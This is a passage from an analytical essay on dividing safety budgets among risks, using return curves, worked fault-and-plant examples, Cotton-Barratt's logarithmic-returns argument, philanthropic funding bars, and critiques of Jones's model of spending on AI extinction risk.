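The first million dollars prevents about 49 deaths a year if spent on the fault and about half a death if spent on the plant. The government should therefore spend only on the fault until its risk falls to the plant's level of 10 deaths a year, which takes $92 million, and then split any further money equally between the two. With a budget of $100 million, the fault gets $96 million and the plant $4 million, leaving about 8.2 expected deaths a year at each. With $1 billion, the fault gets $546 million and the plant $454 million, so the budgets are fairly similar even though the fault's initial risk is a hundred times the plant's.

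Of the curves here, this is the only one for which following the EPA's slogan "worst first" leads to the right budget, provided "worst" means the largest residual risk and k is the same for every risk.

The plant's best budget depends heavily on the curve. As the total budget grows, the plant's share stays the same on the power curves but rises from nothing to nearly half with exponential decay.

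| Return curve | Plant's budget out of $50 million | Out of $100 million | Out of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power curve, n = 2 | $4.5 million | $9.1 million | $91 million |
| Logarithmic (n = 1) | $0.5 million | $1 million | $9.9 million |
| Power curve, n = 0.375 | $230 | $460 | $4,600 |
| Exponential decay, k = 0.05 | nothing | $3.9 million | $454 million |

### How much a wrong division costs

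A split that looks badly wrong can still do almost as much good as the best one. If risk decays exponentially with spending and the budget is $100 million, the proportional split leaves 16.6 expected deaths a year and the best split leaves 16.4. The difference is small because both splits give nearly all the money to the fault, which accounts for nearly all the deaths that the money can prevent.

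The proportional split does worse in other cases. If n is 2 and the risk left after spending $x million is R/x, the proportional split leaves about 20 expected deaths a year, compared with 12 for the best split. With exponential decay and a budget of $1 billion, it leaves about six deaths a year at the plant because it puts $990 million into the fault, more than is needed to make the fault safe. The best split prevents almost every death at both places.

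An Open Philanthropy worksheet gives a real example of the same effect. It divides $2.5 billion among health and income programmes in poor and rich countries, using power curves with n of 0.375 for most of them. If the funder values a year of healthy life in a poor country the same as one unit of income gain there, health and income programmes in poor countries each get $1,074 million. If it doubles the value of health, those health programmes get $2,035 million and the income programmes get $321 million. The ratio between the two budgets rises from 1 to about 6.3, which matches the formula's prediction of 2^(1/0.375). If the higher value is correct but the funder divides its money using the lower one, it still does 92% as much good as it could have done.

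Near the best division of money among risks, the marginal returns are almost equal, so moving money changes little. On a flat curve, they stay almost equal over a wide range of divisions. A government that can't estimate its return curves precisely may therefore lose little by getting the shares somewhat wrong. It loses much more if it gives nothing to a risk whose opportunities are nearly untouched, or keeps funding one where money has stopped helping.

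### Increasing returns

On all of these curves, returns fall from the first dollar. Suppose instead that spending $x million on a risk removes (x/100)² of it, so that each dollar does more good than the one before. Then $50 million removes a quarter of the risk and $100 million removes all of it. Spending everything on the fault prevents 1,000 deaths a year, while the proportional split prevents about 980.

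The marginal returns are equal when the fault gets $1 million and the plant gets $99 million. That split prevents fewer than 10 deaths a year, and it is the worst one possible, because moving money in either direction would save more people. When returns are increasing, equal marginal returns can therefore mark the worst split instead of the best. The government should compare how many deaths it would prevent by spending the whole budget on each risk, and fund the one where it would prevent the most.

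A programme's returns are usually low while it pays for its buildings, staff or equipment, then rise, and eventually fall as it runs out of good opportunities. Suppose a new safety system for the plant costs $10 million, would prevent nine of the ten deaths a year, and does nothing until it is complete. Assume the fault still follows the exponential curve. If the government has put all $100 million into the fault, the last $10 million there prevents only 4.4 deaths a year, so it should spend that money on the safety system instead. Someone who looked only at the next dollar would never start the system, and the plant's proportional share of $1 million would pay for only a tenth of it, which would prevent no deaths. This was Shifrin's worry about small programmes at the EPA. The remedy is to compare the average return on the whole project with the best alternative use of the same $10 million.

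Such projects also make it harder for several funders to act separately. When returns diminish, each donor can look for the best use of the next dollar, given what the others have done. But if ten donors have $1 million each and the safety system costs $10 million, no donor can achieve anything alone. They might make pledges that take effect only if the whole sum is raised. Without such an arrangement, all ten could reasonably give to something less useful, and a project's lack of other funding would be a poor guide to how much good a first donation would do.

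### Why research might have logarithmic returns

Assuming logarithmic returns makes the sums easy. The mathematician Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, also offers a reason to expect them in research, lobbying and other fields with many different problems that each need solving only once.

He starts by assuming that the difficulty of the problems ranges fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, so that about as many cost $1 million to $10 million to solve as cost $10 million to $100 million. He also assumes that harder problems are, on the whole, no more or less valuable to solve than easier ones, and that no single problem is worth far more than all the rest.

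Suppose a field has ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each, and solving any one of them removes 1% of a risk. If researchers solve the cheapest ones first, the first $10 million removes 10% of the risk, the next 10% costs $100 million, and the 10% after that costs $1 billion. Each roughly tenfold increase in total spending removes the same amount of risk, so the risk removed grows roughly with the logarithm of spending.

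Researchers don't always know which problems are easiest, so Cotton-Barratt also considers other ways of choosing. If researchers know the costs and benefits, they start with the problems that offer the most benefit per dollar. When costs range over many orders of magnitude and benefits vary much less, the benefit-to-cost ratio also ranges over many orders of magnitude, so the same reasoning gives roughly logarithmic returns across the middle of the field.

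Researchers who know nothing about the problems in their field might divide their resources equally among all of them. Cotton-Barratt modelled this in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. A logarithmic curve predicts that the marginal return should halve as total spending rises from 1,000 units to 2,000. In the spreadsheet it fell by a factor of only 1.4, because researchers had fewer unsolved problems to divide their effort among. With 200 problems, spread over a wider range of difficulty, it fell by a factor of 1.9. He doubts that this slower fall happens much in practice, since work in a field tends to raise new questions.

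He expects the approximation to be worst near the beginning and end of a field, where there are too few problems of each difficulty for the averages to hold. It also fails when one discovery matters far more than the others, because progress then comes in a single jump. It doesn't suit repetitive work either. If every bridge in a country costs the same to strengthen and is equally dangerous, returns stay constant until the last bridge is done.

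Asteroid searches depart from the model in another way. Large asteroids are generally brighter than small ones, so the most dangerous tend to be the easiest to find. When the easiest problems are also the most valuable to solve, early spending does unusually more good than later spending, and returns fall faster than logarithmically. AI safety research looks closer to the kind of field Cotton-Barratt describes, although people who think one unsolved problem accounts for most of the danger would reject his assumption about benefits.

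### A single problem of unknown difficulty

A related argument applies when one problem accounts for most of the risk. Cotton-Barratt supposes that research on a problem produces nothing until spending reaches some threshold, and that nobody knows even the threshold's order of magnitude. The actual return curve is a step, but before the work starts the expected curve is smooth, because the step could be anywhere.

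Suppose the threshold could be anywhere from $1 million to $1 billion, and researchers give each tenfold range the same one-in-three chance of containing it. If a is the lower limit and b is the upper limit, the chance of success by the time they have spent z is

ln(z/a) / ln(b/a)

Each doubling of spending adds the same chance of success, so expected returns grow logarithmically with spending, even though the actual returns are all or nothing. Expected returns are what matter to a funder, who has to decide before knowing the outcome.

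Spending money without success also changes the estimate. Before starting, researchers would give the 101st million about a 0.14% chance of being the one that solves the problem. If they have spent $100 million and failed, they know the threshold lies between $100 million and $1 billion, and the chance for the next million rises to 0.43%. On these assumptions, the chance then falls until they have spent about $370 million, and rises again as they approach $1 billion. The later rise comes entirely from the assumption that $1 billion is certain to be enough. As Cotton-Barratt notes, some problems are impossible to solve. A long run of failures also makes it more likely that this is one of them.

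Any firm knowledge of the cost also changes the curve. If solving the problem requires a clever idea and then 1,000 units of routine work, no effort smaller than 1,000 units can succeed, and much of the chance of success may lie just above that point. If a slow but certain method takes 100,000 units, the chance of success jumps at that level, and a government might then reasonably fund the whole method instead of a small share of it.

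### Why returns might fall more slowly

A funder can also rank the opportunities in a field from best to worst. In many fields, a few are excellent and many are mediocre. Under a Pareto distribution, which captures this pattern, the amount of money a funder could spend at a return of at least q is proportional to q^(−α), where the tail index α measures how quickly good opportunities become rare.

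Suppose α is 2 and there are $1 million worth of projects that prevent at least 16 deaths per million dollars. If the funder halves its standard to eight deaths, it can spend four times as much, or $4 million. If it halves the standard again to four deaths, it can spend $16 million. So when it funds the best projects first, spending 16 times as much reduces the marginal return by a factor of four. In general, the marginal return is proportional to x^(−1/α), which is a power curve with n = 1/α.

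When α is 1, the curve is logarithmic. This was the case in the imaginary research field, where the problems that cost $10 million each took ten times as much money in total as those that cost $1 million each, and solving them did a tenth as much good per dollar. An α of about 2.7 gives the curve with n of 0.375, under which the plant got only $460.

Which of these is more realistic depends on what the money buys. A funder that advertises research grants may receive many mediocre proposals, so it could spend a lot more by lowering its standard a little, which would mean a high α and a flat curve. But major breakthroughs in the same field could still be scarce enough that the researchers themselves face logarithmic returns.

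Returns can also fall faster than logarithmically. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* considers people choosing among lines of inquiry that differ in promise by many orders of magnitude. If they can tell roughly which are the most promising, they pursue those first, and the rest add so little that total progress never passes a fixed limit. A Pareto distribution with α below 1 has a similar effect, because a handful of opportunities are worth more than all the later ones combined. In either case, a field could have been an excellent investment when it began even if it looks hopeless to its current researchers.

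None of these distributions holds all the way up to the best opportunity. When α is 1 or less, the formula implies that the first dollar spent in an untouched field does an unlimited total amount of good, which no real project does. The formulas are more useful for comparing a budget of $100 million with one of $200 million than for estimating what the first thousand dollars would do.

### Evidence on real curves

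The best-documented estimate comes from global health. Open Philanthropy models the programmes that GiveWell recommends with n of 0.375, so doubling their funding reduces the marginal return by 23%. It assumes closer to logarithmic returns for research and advocacy, reasoning that these depend on people, while health programmes mostly buy goods such as bed nets and drugs, which are easy to buy in larger quantities. The assumption about research is a starting point rather than a measurement, and the funder isn't confident that its overall bar is correct to within a factor of two.

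The flat curve also can't continue indefinitely. About five million children under five die each year. At the marginal cost that the funder estimated in 2021, preventing all those deaths would cost $20 billion to $35 billion a year, even if the cost per death never rose. Programmes ten times as effective would therefore need only about $3 billion a year to do as much good as ending child mortality. A power curve with n of 0.375 sets no limit on the total good that spending can do, so it can describe only part of the range.

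A single funder's returns can diminish more slowly than those of the whole field. In *Our planned allocation to GiveWell’s recommendations* (2023), Berger and Oehlsen pointed out that other donors would pay for GiveWell's best opportunities anyway, so their own money would fund opportunities of fairly similar value. Suppose other donors give $300 million to programmes with n of 0.375, and one funder doubles its contribution from $100 million to $200 million. The total rises by a quarter and the marginal return falls by 8%, compared with 23% if that funder were the only donor.

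On a flat curve, small changes in the bar cause large changes in the budget. Open Philanthropy committed $350 million to GiveWell's recommendations in 2022. It then raised its bar from between 1,100x and 1,200x to just over 2,000x, partly because its assets had fallen by about a third, and reduced the commitment to $100 million a year. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) reports that the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has lowered the bar from about 2,000x to about 1,000x and increased its 2026 commitment from $175 million to $1 billion, mainly because it now expects more money to be available in future.

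Halving the bar would multiply total spending by 6.3 on a power curve with n of 0.375, but only by 2 on a logarithmic curve. Coefficient Giving's commitment rose by a factor of 5.7, which is close to the power curve's prediction but isn't good evidence for that curve. The formula describes total spending on these programmes, of which Coefficient Giving provides only a part, and Coefficient Giving was already using this kind of model to set its budgets. The increase is also a one-off, which it hopes will help charities grow in time for later donors.

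How steeply returns diminish depends partly on how fast spending grows. A programme that gets twice as much money this year may still have the same staff, so returns fall steeply at first. If it has several years to hire and train people, the same increase could do much more good. The NIH's difficulties after Congress suddenly raised funding for Alzheimer's disease may partly reflect the speed of the increase, and a return curve estimated from such a rapid increase would be too pessimistic about slower growth.

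The evidence on research covers a longer period but is harder to interpret. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) cites supporting data including drug approvals, historical progress in research, and experience curves, which relate an industry's costs to how much it has produced. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* reports that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Logarithmic returns would produce that fall if the industry's accumulated spending had grown a hundredfold over the same period.

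The fall can't all be due to companies running out of easy discoveries, because over those sixty years regulators also came to demand larger trials and new drugs had to compete with effective older ones. Approvals per dollar rose slightly after 2010, but fewer patients were eligible for each new drug. Counting approvals gives a drug for a rare disease the same weight as one for a common disease, so a funder who wanted to know the health benefit of the next dollar would have to measure it separately.

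Return curves for preventing catastrophes are even harder to estimate, because nobody can count the catastrophes that didn't happen. Careful evaluators can disagree widely about marginal returns even for ordinary grants. *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) reports that staff at Coefficient Giving and GiveWell each assessed a sample of the other's grants. They agreed closely on GiveWell's grants, most of which pay for well-tested health programmes. But Coefficient Giving's estimates for its own grants, many of which fund research and policy, were about three times as high as GiveWell's. If they disagreed that much about a whole field with logarithmic returns, Coefficient Giving's best budget for it, relative to other fields, would be three times GiveWell's. With n of 0.375, it would be almost 19 times GiveWell's.

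## How the ease of reducing a risk changes the right budget

When a risk becomes harder to reduce, there is a reason to spend less on it and a reason to spend more. Suppose everything a government could do about the earthquake fault suddenly cost ten times as much. The first million dollars would prevent a tenth as many deaths, which is a reason to spend less. But the government would also have to spend ten times as much to finish the most useful work, so returns would fall ten times more slowly, which is a reason to spend more.

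On a logarithmic curve, the two effects cancel. Replacing ln x with ln(x/10) lowers the total risk removed, but the slope at each level of spending is still 1/x, so the fault's best budget doesn't change. On a steeper power curve, with n = 2, the higher prices would roughly triple the fault's budget relative to the plant's. On a flat one, with n = 0.375, they would cut it to about 1/46 of its previous size. With exponential decay, the effect also depends on the total budget.

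### When the harder problem gets more money

When each million dollars removed about 5% of the remaining risk at both the fault and the chemical plant, the best split of $1 billion was $546 million for the fault and $454 million for the plant. If each million instead removes only 0.05% of the remaining risk at the fault, k is 0.0005 there and still 0.05 at the plant. The expected losses are 1,000 deaths a year at the fault and 10 at the plant, so kR is 0.5 in both places, and the first million spent at either one prevents about half a death a year.

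As before, the best budget for each is x = (1/k) ln(kR / m). Both have the same kR, and so the same logarithm, which makes their budgets proportional to 1/k. This is 2,000 for the fault and 20 for the plant, so the best split is 100 to 1 in the fault's favor whatever the total, as under the proportional rule.

The fault now gets $990 million of the $1 billion, almost double its earlier budget, because its risk is a hundred times harder to reduce. When that risk was easy to reduce, the government could remove nearly all of it and still have plenty left for the plant. Now even $990 million removes only 39% of it, and the last million spent on the fault still does as much good as it would at the plant.

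If the risk from the fault were even harder to reduce, with k of 0.0001, the first $1 million spent on it would prevent only a tenth of a death. The government would then spend the first $32 million on the plant and nearly everything after that on the fault.

| Share of the fault's remaining risk that $1 million removes | Fault's best budget out of $30 million | Out of $100 million | Out of $1 billion |
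|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $30 million | $96 million | $546 million |
| 0.05% | $29.7 million | $99 million | $990 million |
| 0.01% | nothing | $68 million | $966 million |

A small budget should not go to the problems that are hardest to reduce, but most of a large budget may have to, because the easy work runs out. The proportional rule gives the right answer in the middle row only because the fault exceeds the plant by the same factor in both size and difficulty, as it would if it consisted of 100 identical plants.

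A risk can also be hard to reduce because no amount of money would remove part of it. Suppose engineers can't prevent 80% of the deaths expected at the fault, but can prevent the rest as easily as in the top row. The fault should then be budgeted as a risk of 200 deaths a year. Its best budget out of $100 million falls from $96 million to $80 million, and there is no opposing effect. When someone calls a risk intractable, it matters whether they mean that progress is expensive or that most of the danger can't be removed.

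### What removing a risk is worth

If the government can choose the total as well as the split, it also has to compare safety with everything else it could buy. At $10 million per death prevented, people would pay up to $100 million a year to remove the plant's ten expected deaths. Their willingness to pay is the same whether the remedy is cheap, expensive or unknown.

The best amount to spend depends on how effective the remedy is. The government should stop when another $1 million prevents only a tenth of a death, because preventing a tenth of a death is worth $1 million. With k of 0.05, it should spend $32 million, which prevents eight of the ten deaths. With k of 0.5, it needs only $8 million to prevent almost all of them. With k of 0.01, even the first million only just pays for itself, so the best budget is zero. Willingness to pay is $100 million in all three cases.

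The best budget is (1/k) ln(kW), where W is willingness to pay in millions of dollars. For a given W, the budget is largest when kW equals e, about 2.72, so that the first dollar buys $2.72 worth of safety. The budget is then W/e, or 37% of willingness to pay. A more effective or less effective remedy calls for a smaller budget. Removing all the risk from the fault would be worth $10 billion a year, but the best budget is $124 million if k is 0.05 and $3.2 billion if k is 0.0005.

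### Why a company might not protect its most vulnerable data

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, found the same 37% ceiling for companies protecting their data. In their model, vulnerability is the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more on security. They found that whether the best level of spending always rises with vulnerability depends on the return curve.

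On one of Gordon and Loeb's curves, spending $100,000 squares the chance that an attack succeeds. A chance of 0.5 falls to 0.25, but a chance of 0.9 falls only to 0.81, so very vulnerable data is very expensive to protect. Suppose the loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks, is $400,000. If an attack would succeed with a chance of 0.5, the best amount to spend is about $47,000. At 0.65 it is $26,000. Below about 0.1 it is nothing, because there is little to protect against. It is also nothing above about 0.7, even though the expected loss has risen to $280,000. Gordon and Loeb's example of such vulnerable information is a company's plan to sell one of its divisions. So many people may know about the sale that monitoring them all would cost more than the secret is worth.

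On their other curve, each dollar removes the same share of the risk however vulnerable the data is. With comparable figures, the best budget is zero at a vulnerability of 0.25, about $41,000 at 0.5 and $100,000 at 1. Raising the vulnerability from 0.5 to 1 doubles the expected loss from $200,000 to $400,000 and multiplies the best budget by 2.4. Both curves satisfy the same general assumptions about security, so we can't tell from the size of two risks alone whether the larger one should get more money.

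Gordon and Loeb's business school summarised their result by saying that it is generally uneconomical to spend more than 37% of the expected loss (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2007). That limit depends on the curves, which Gordon and Loeb chose for simplicity and did not fit to data. If a single $190,000 repair would remove an expected loss of $200,000 and nothing cheaper would help, the company should spend 95% of the expected loss. They also excluded catastrophic losses, because they assumed a company that cares only about averages, and few companies would think that way about a loss that could destroy them. Their reasoning is useful here, but their percentages shouldn't be applied to pandemics or AI.

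### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

Jones's model applies similar reasoning to extinction. One person, standing for the whole country, divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction from AI. If extinction doesn't happen, that person enjoys the rest of a normal life. The aim is to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) β V, where c + x = y

Here y is income, c is consumption, x is spending on safety, and u(c) is the well-being that consumption brings. The chance of extinction after spending x is δ(x), V is the well-being of the rest of life, and β reduces it slightly because it comes later. At the best division, a dollar does equal good either way:

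u′(c) = −δ′(x) β V

Jones rearranges this to show what the budget depends on. If s is the share of income spent on safety, then

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, so it measures tractability. The value of life is expressed as a multiple of a year's consumption, about 180 for an American whose life is worth $10 million and who consumes $56,000 a year. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the country should spend about 1.8% of its income, which is the product of those two numbers and 180.

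This looks like the proportional rule, since doubling the risk doubles the right-hand side. But the risk in the formula is what remains after the spending, and effectiveness also changes as spending rises. To find the budget, Jones needs a curve for the remaining risk. In a slightly simplified notation, it is

δ = δ₀ [(1 − φ) + φ (1 − ξ)^X]

The risk before any spending is δ₀, and φ is the share of it that spending could remove. X is total spending measured in years of gross domestic product (GDP), and ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. In Jones's baseline, δ₀ is 1% and φ and ξ are both 0.5. Spending one year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%, spending a second year's GDP would cut it to 0.625%, and no amount of spending would cut it below 0.5%. Jones has no measurements of φ or ξ, so he tries a wide range of both.

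In the baseline, the danger arrives after ten years, and the country spends the same share of GDP in each of those years. By then a typical adult has fewer years left, so Jones reduces the value of life from 180 years of consumption to about 120. He counts only people already alive. Giving weight to one future generation as large as the present one raises the baseline budget from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%.

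| Change from Jones's baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.1% | nothing | 0.10% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| Spending less effective (ξ = 0.2) | 7.2% | 0.93% |
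| Spending more effective (ξ = 0.8) | 12.5% | 0.57% |

### Testing the proportional rule

Jones's budgets are close to proportional to the risk between 0.5% and 1%, but doubling the risk again, to 2%, raises the budget by less than half. Each doubling adds about 7.5 percentage points to the budget.

This is because spending a year's GDP halves the removable risk on the baseline curve. If the risk doubles, spending another year's GDP returns it to its original level, which over a decade is 10% of GDP a year. The actual increase in spending is smaller because people value each dollar of consumption more as they have less of it.

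When the risk is low, the best budget rises much faster than the risk. With Jones's other baseline figures unchanged, the budget is zero until the risk reaches about 0.24%. It is 0.6% of GDP at a risk of 0.25% and 8.3% at 0.5%, so doubling the risk multiplies the budget by about 13. Small risks therefore get less than a proportional share because they are below the level at which spending is worthwhile, and very large risks get less because returns diminish.

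The results for effectiveness (ξ) show both effects of tractability. Raising ξ from 0.2 to 0.5 more than doubles the best budget, because spending that was barely worthwhile becomes clearly so. Raising it further to 0.8 reduces the budget from 15.8% to 12.5%, because less money can now remove more risk. The smaller budget eliminates 87% of the removable risk, up from 67%. Solving Jones's equation for other values puts the largest budget at a ξ of about 0.46, very close to his baseline. Almost any evidence that safety spending works better or worse than he assumes would therefore be a reason to spend less than his baseline figure.

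Raising φ, the share of the risk that money can remove, always raises the budget. In the equation, φ matters only through its product with the initial risk, so a 1% risk of which a quarter is removable gets the same budget, 8.3%, as a 0.5% risk of which half is removable.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the initial risk from between 0% and 2%, φ from between 0 and 1, ξ from between 0 and 0.99, and the value of life from between $5 million and $15 million. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in 33% of the runs. When he raised the maximum initial risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with a zero budget fell to 13%. In each run, the government knows its risk and how well spending would reduce it, so 8.1% isn't necessarily the right budget for a government that has to choose without knowing either.

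### A budget larger than the benefit

The pattern in these budgets does not depend on their level, which is too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 158% of a year's GDP. By Jones's own estimate, removing the entire 1% risk would be worth only about 120% of a year's GDP. This spending removes a third of the risk, which is worth about 40%, so it costs about four times as much as the benefit is worth.

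The mismatch seems to come from the units. Jones credits safety spending with ten years' worth of effect, but in the equation he compares this with the loss of one year's consumption. In his introduction, he spreads willingness to pay over the whole period and gets 5% to 10% of income a year before allowing for effectiveness. The baseline result is higher than that, even though it allows for effectiveness.

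Counting the cost in all ten years makes spending ten times harder to justify, which has the same effect on the budget as dividing the risk by ten. The budgets Jones gives for risks of 0.5%, 1% and 2% then apply to risks of 5%, 10% and 20%. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4% instead of 0.24%. At a risk of 1%, the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best budget is zero unless the remedy is more effective than in the baseline. Even with the ideal remedy, the 37% ceiling would limit this budget to about 2.2% of GDP a year, because only half of the risk can be removed. The simulations would produce a lower average budget and more budgets of zero.

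The pattern still holds, because the curve is the same with every risk multiplied by ten. A good part of Jones's conclusion also holds for anyone who accepts the survey of AI researchers. Its medians of 5% and 10% would justify spending 8.3% and 15.8% of GDP a year with his baseline remedy. But he presents 1% as a cautious figure that already justifies large budgets, and it does not justify them when the risk is counted consistently.

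Jones ended his August 2025 slides with a more modest proposal. He suggested that the United States could easily justify spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP. This is easier to check than a claim about the best budget, because it only requires estimating what $100 billion a year would achieve. The spending comes to about $290 per American a year, or $2,900 over a decade. At $10 million a life, it pays for itself if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points. On his baseline curve, it lowers a 1% risk by about 0.01 points, which isn't enough, but it lowers a 5% risk by nearly 0.06 points, which is worth about twice what it costs.

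### A price is not a budget

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much larger figures because they ask a different question. They consider a future where AI has taken over the main decisions in the economy, and ask what fixed share of consumption a planner acting for everyone would give up every year, forever, to be certain that the AI is safe. To avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption.

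The figure is so high partly because the planner stands to lose the rapid growth that a safe AI would bring. Growiec and Prettner assume that this growth would be 30% a year, so people who gave up seven-eighths of their consumption would return to their original level in about seven years. If growth were only 5%, the planner would give up 71% of consumption. Even for two risks of 1% each, one immediate and the other fifty years later, they find that the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption a year.

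They conclude that the world is spending far too little on AI safety, and compare their results with an estimate that it spent about $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. But they calculate the value of removing the risk completely, and don't model how spending lowers it. The planner would pay 87.5% for a guarantee of safety, but no such guarantee is available. That figure would be the same whether $1 billion of research could make AI safe or no research could help at all, even though the right budget would be $1 billion in the first case and nothing in the second.

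High willingness to pay to remove a risk can justify funding projects with a small chance of success, though someone has to estimate that chance. If removing a risk is worth $10 trillion, a project with a 1 in 1,000 chance of removing it is worth up to $10 billion.

### Objections to Jones's model

Critics have found the model weakest on how effectively spending reduces risk. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questions most parts of Jones's paper, starting with the comparison to Covid-19. Jones points out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a death rate of around 0.3%. Lashkari replies that people knew what they were buying then and what it cost, while with AI it is less clear what the investment would even be.

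The slides also show how much the best budget depends on the assumed effectiveness of spending. With a 1% risk and a life valued at $10 million, the best spending per person is roughly $100,000 multiplied by effectiveness. Jones's rough value for effectiveness, 0.01, gives $1,000. His full model gives 16% of $86,000, or about $14,000, mostly because its effectiveness is about 0.28 at the baseline budget. Neither effectiveness value comes from data.

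Lashkari also doubts that spending on safety can be separated from decisions about how fast to develop AI. Most proposals for reducing the risk would affect development too. If a country reduces the risk mainly by slowing down, the cost is the growth it gives up, which won't appear in any safety budget. Jones takes the country's income as given, so his model omits this cost. His own list of strategies begins with slowing down and investing in safety research, which suggests that the omission matters. Including the cost could make the best safety budget smaller if slowing down achieves most of the reduction in risk, or larger if research allows a country to avoid slowing down.

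Another objection is that the experts surveyed may be overconfident or influenced by how a question is worded. Lashkari quotes critics who think the survey's organisers framed it around their own worries about extinction. These possible biases matter more when the cost is counted for the whole decade. Jones's baseline remedy then justifies a very large budget if the true risk is 5%, but none if it is 2%. Lashkari and Chevalier both question whether extinction is the same as the death of every individual. Lashkari also asks whether the model should allow for people learning more about the danger as AI develops.

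In his August 2025 slides, Jones keeps the same model and numbers and doesn't answer these objections directly. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, quotes him as saying he can't give the exact number but it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

In Jones's model, more spending always lowers the risk, at least slightly. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post that cites Jones to argue that spending should be over a thousand times higher, feared that $100 billion a year might instead do more harm than good. The commenter noted that people who work on AI risk often accuse one another of making it worse. If half of the money lowered the risk and the other half raised it by as much, effectiveness would be zero and the best budget would also be zero, however large the risk.

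## What existing spending does and does not show

Jones had to guess how well money would reduce the risk from AI. Existing government and donor spending on a risk is usually easier to find out, so people often use it to judge where more money would help. They reason that the best opportunities in a well-funded field have probably been funded already, while those in an ignored field may still be available.

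### The three-factor formula

The best-known version of this reasoning comes from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. According to *ITN framework*, a reference entry on the movement's online forum, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 for the organisation that became Open Philanthropy, and Cotton-Barratt turned it into an equation in late 2014. The careers charity 80,000 Hours uses the equation to compare problems in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. It multiplies three factors:

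- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in spending
- neglectedness = % increase in spending / extra dollar

The percentages cancel, which leaves the good done per extra dollar. Suppose that solving a problem would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, that people spend $50 million a year on it, and that 1% more spending would solve another 0.1% of it. An extra $1 million is a 2% increase, so it would solve 0.2% of the problem and prevent two deaths a year.

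If importance is R, tractability is t and neglectedness is 1/x, where x is current spending, their product is R t / x. This is the marginal return on a logarithmic curve, where t stays the same as spending rises. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) contrasts this with constant returns, where each dollar removes as much risk as the last. A 1% increase in a large budget then removes more risk than a 1% increase in a small one, so t rises in proportion to x, the two cancel, and the effect of the next dollar doesn't depend on how much has already been spent.

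In practice, 80,000 Hours asks what share of the remaining problem would be solved by doubling the money or staff devoted to it. On a logarithmic curve, this gives the average return over the doubling, which is about 69% of the return on the next dollar. This understatement is harmless if it is the same for every problem. Confusing the original risk with the remaining risk is more serious. For example, more surveys would remove some share of the remaining asteroid hazard. Multiplying that share by the original 1,000 deaths a year, instead of the 91 left in 2010, would overstate the benefit elevenfold.

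When 80,000 Hours applies the formula, its scores imply that some problems are 10,000 times as good to work on as others, but it doesn't believe the real differences are that large. It is reasonably confident in a ranking when the scores imply a hundredfold difference, and treats a thirtyfold difference as a close call.

### Risk per dollar already spent

Because tractability is the hardest of the three factors to estimate, a comparison of risks may leave it out and use only R / x, the expected loss per dollar already spent. A risk with a high R / x looks underfunded by this test, but the test reveals a misallocation only if the risks are equally tractable. It is the proportional rule in another form, since R / x is equal for all risks only when spending on each is proportional to its expected loss. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* used the same test to compare AI safety with military spending,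 which is why it needed its footnote about equal percentage reductions.

Suppose a government faces equal expected losses from pandemics and from solar storms, which can knock out power grids. It spends much less on solar storms, but each dollar spent on them also reduces expected losses by much less.

| | Pandemics | Solar storms |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss (R), deaths a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
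| Current spending (x) | $100 million | $5 million |
| Expected loss per $1 million spent (R / x) | 10 | 200 |
| Tractability (t) | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Deaths a year prevented by another $1 million (R t / x) | 1 | 0.2 |

Solar storms look 20 times as neglected as pandemics, but the next million dollars does five times as much good against pandemics. If the benefit of spending on each risk grows logarithmically, the best division of the $105 million gives solar storms only about $1 million, roughly a fifth of what they get now.

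The test would still be useful if tractability varied much less than R / x. Kwa (2022) argues in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* that it usually varies by no more than a factor of 100. This is plausible when returns are logarithmic. If each doubling of effort solves only 1% of a problem, solving all of it takes 100 doublings, or about 10³⁰ times the original effort, which nobody could supply. A doubling must therefore solve between 1% and 100% of any problem that people could solve.

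On that assumption, a gap in R / x of more than 100 shows which risk the next dollar should go to. If AI and war were equally large risks, a spending ratio of 8,000 to 1 would mean that a dollar for AI safety did at least 80 times as much good. But the range covers only problems that people could solve with enough effort. It can't be used to answer a sceptic who doubts that money can make AI safe, because that sceptic is questioning whether AI safety is one of those problems.

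### Where one problem ends and another begins

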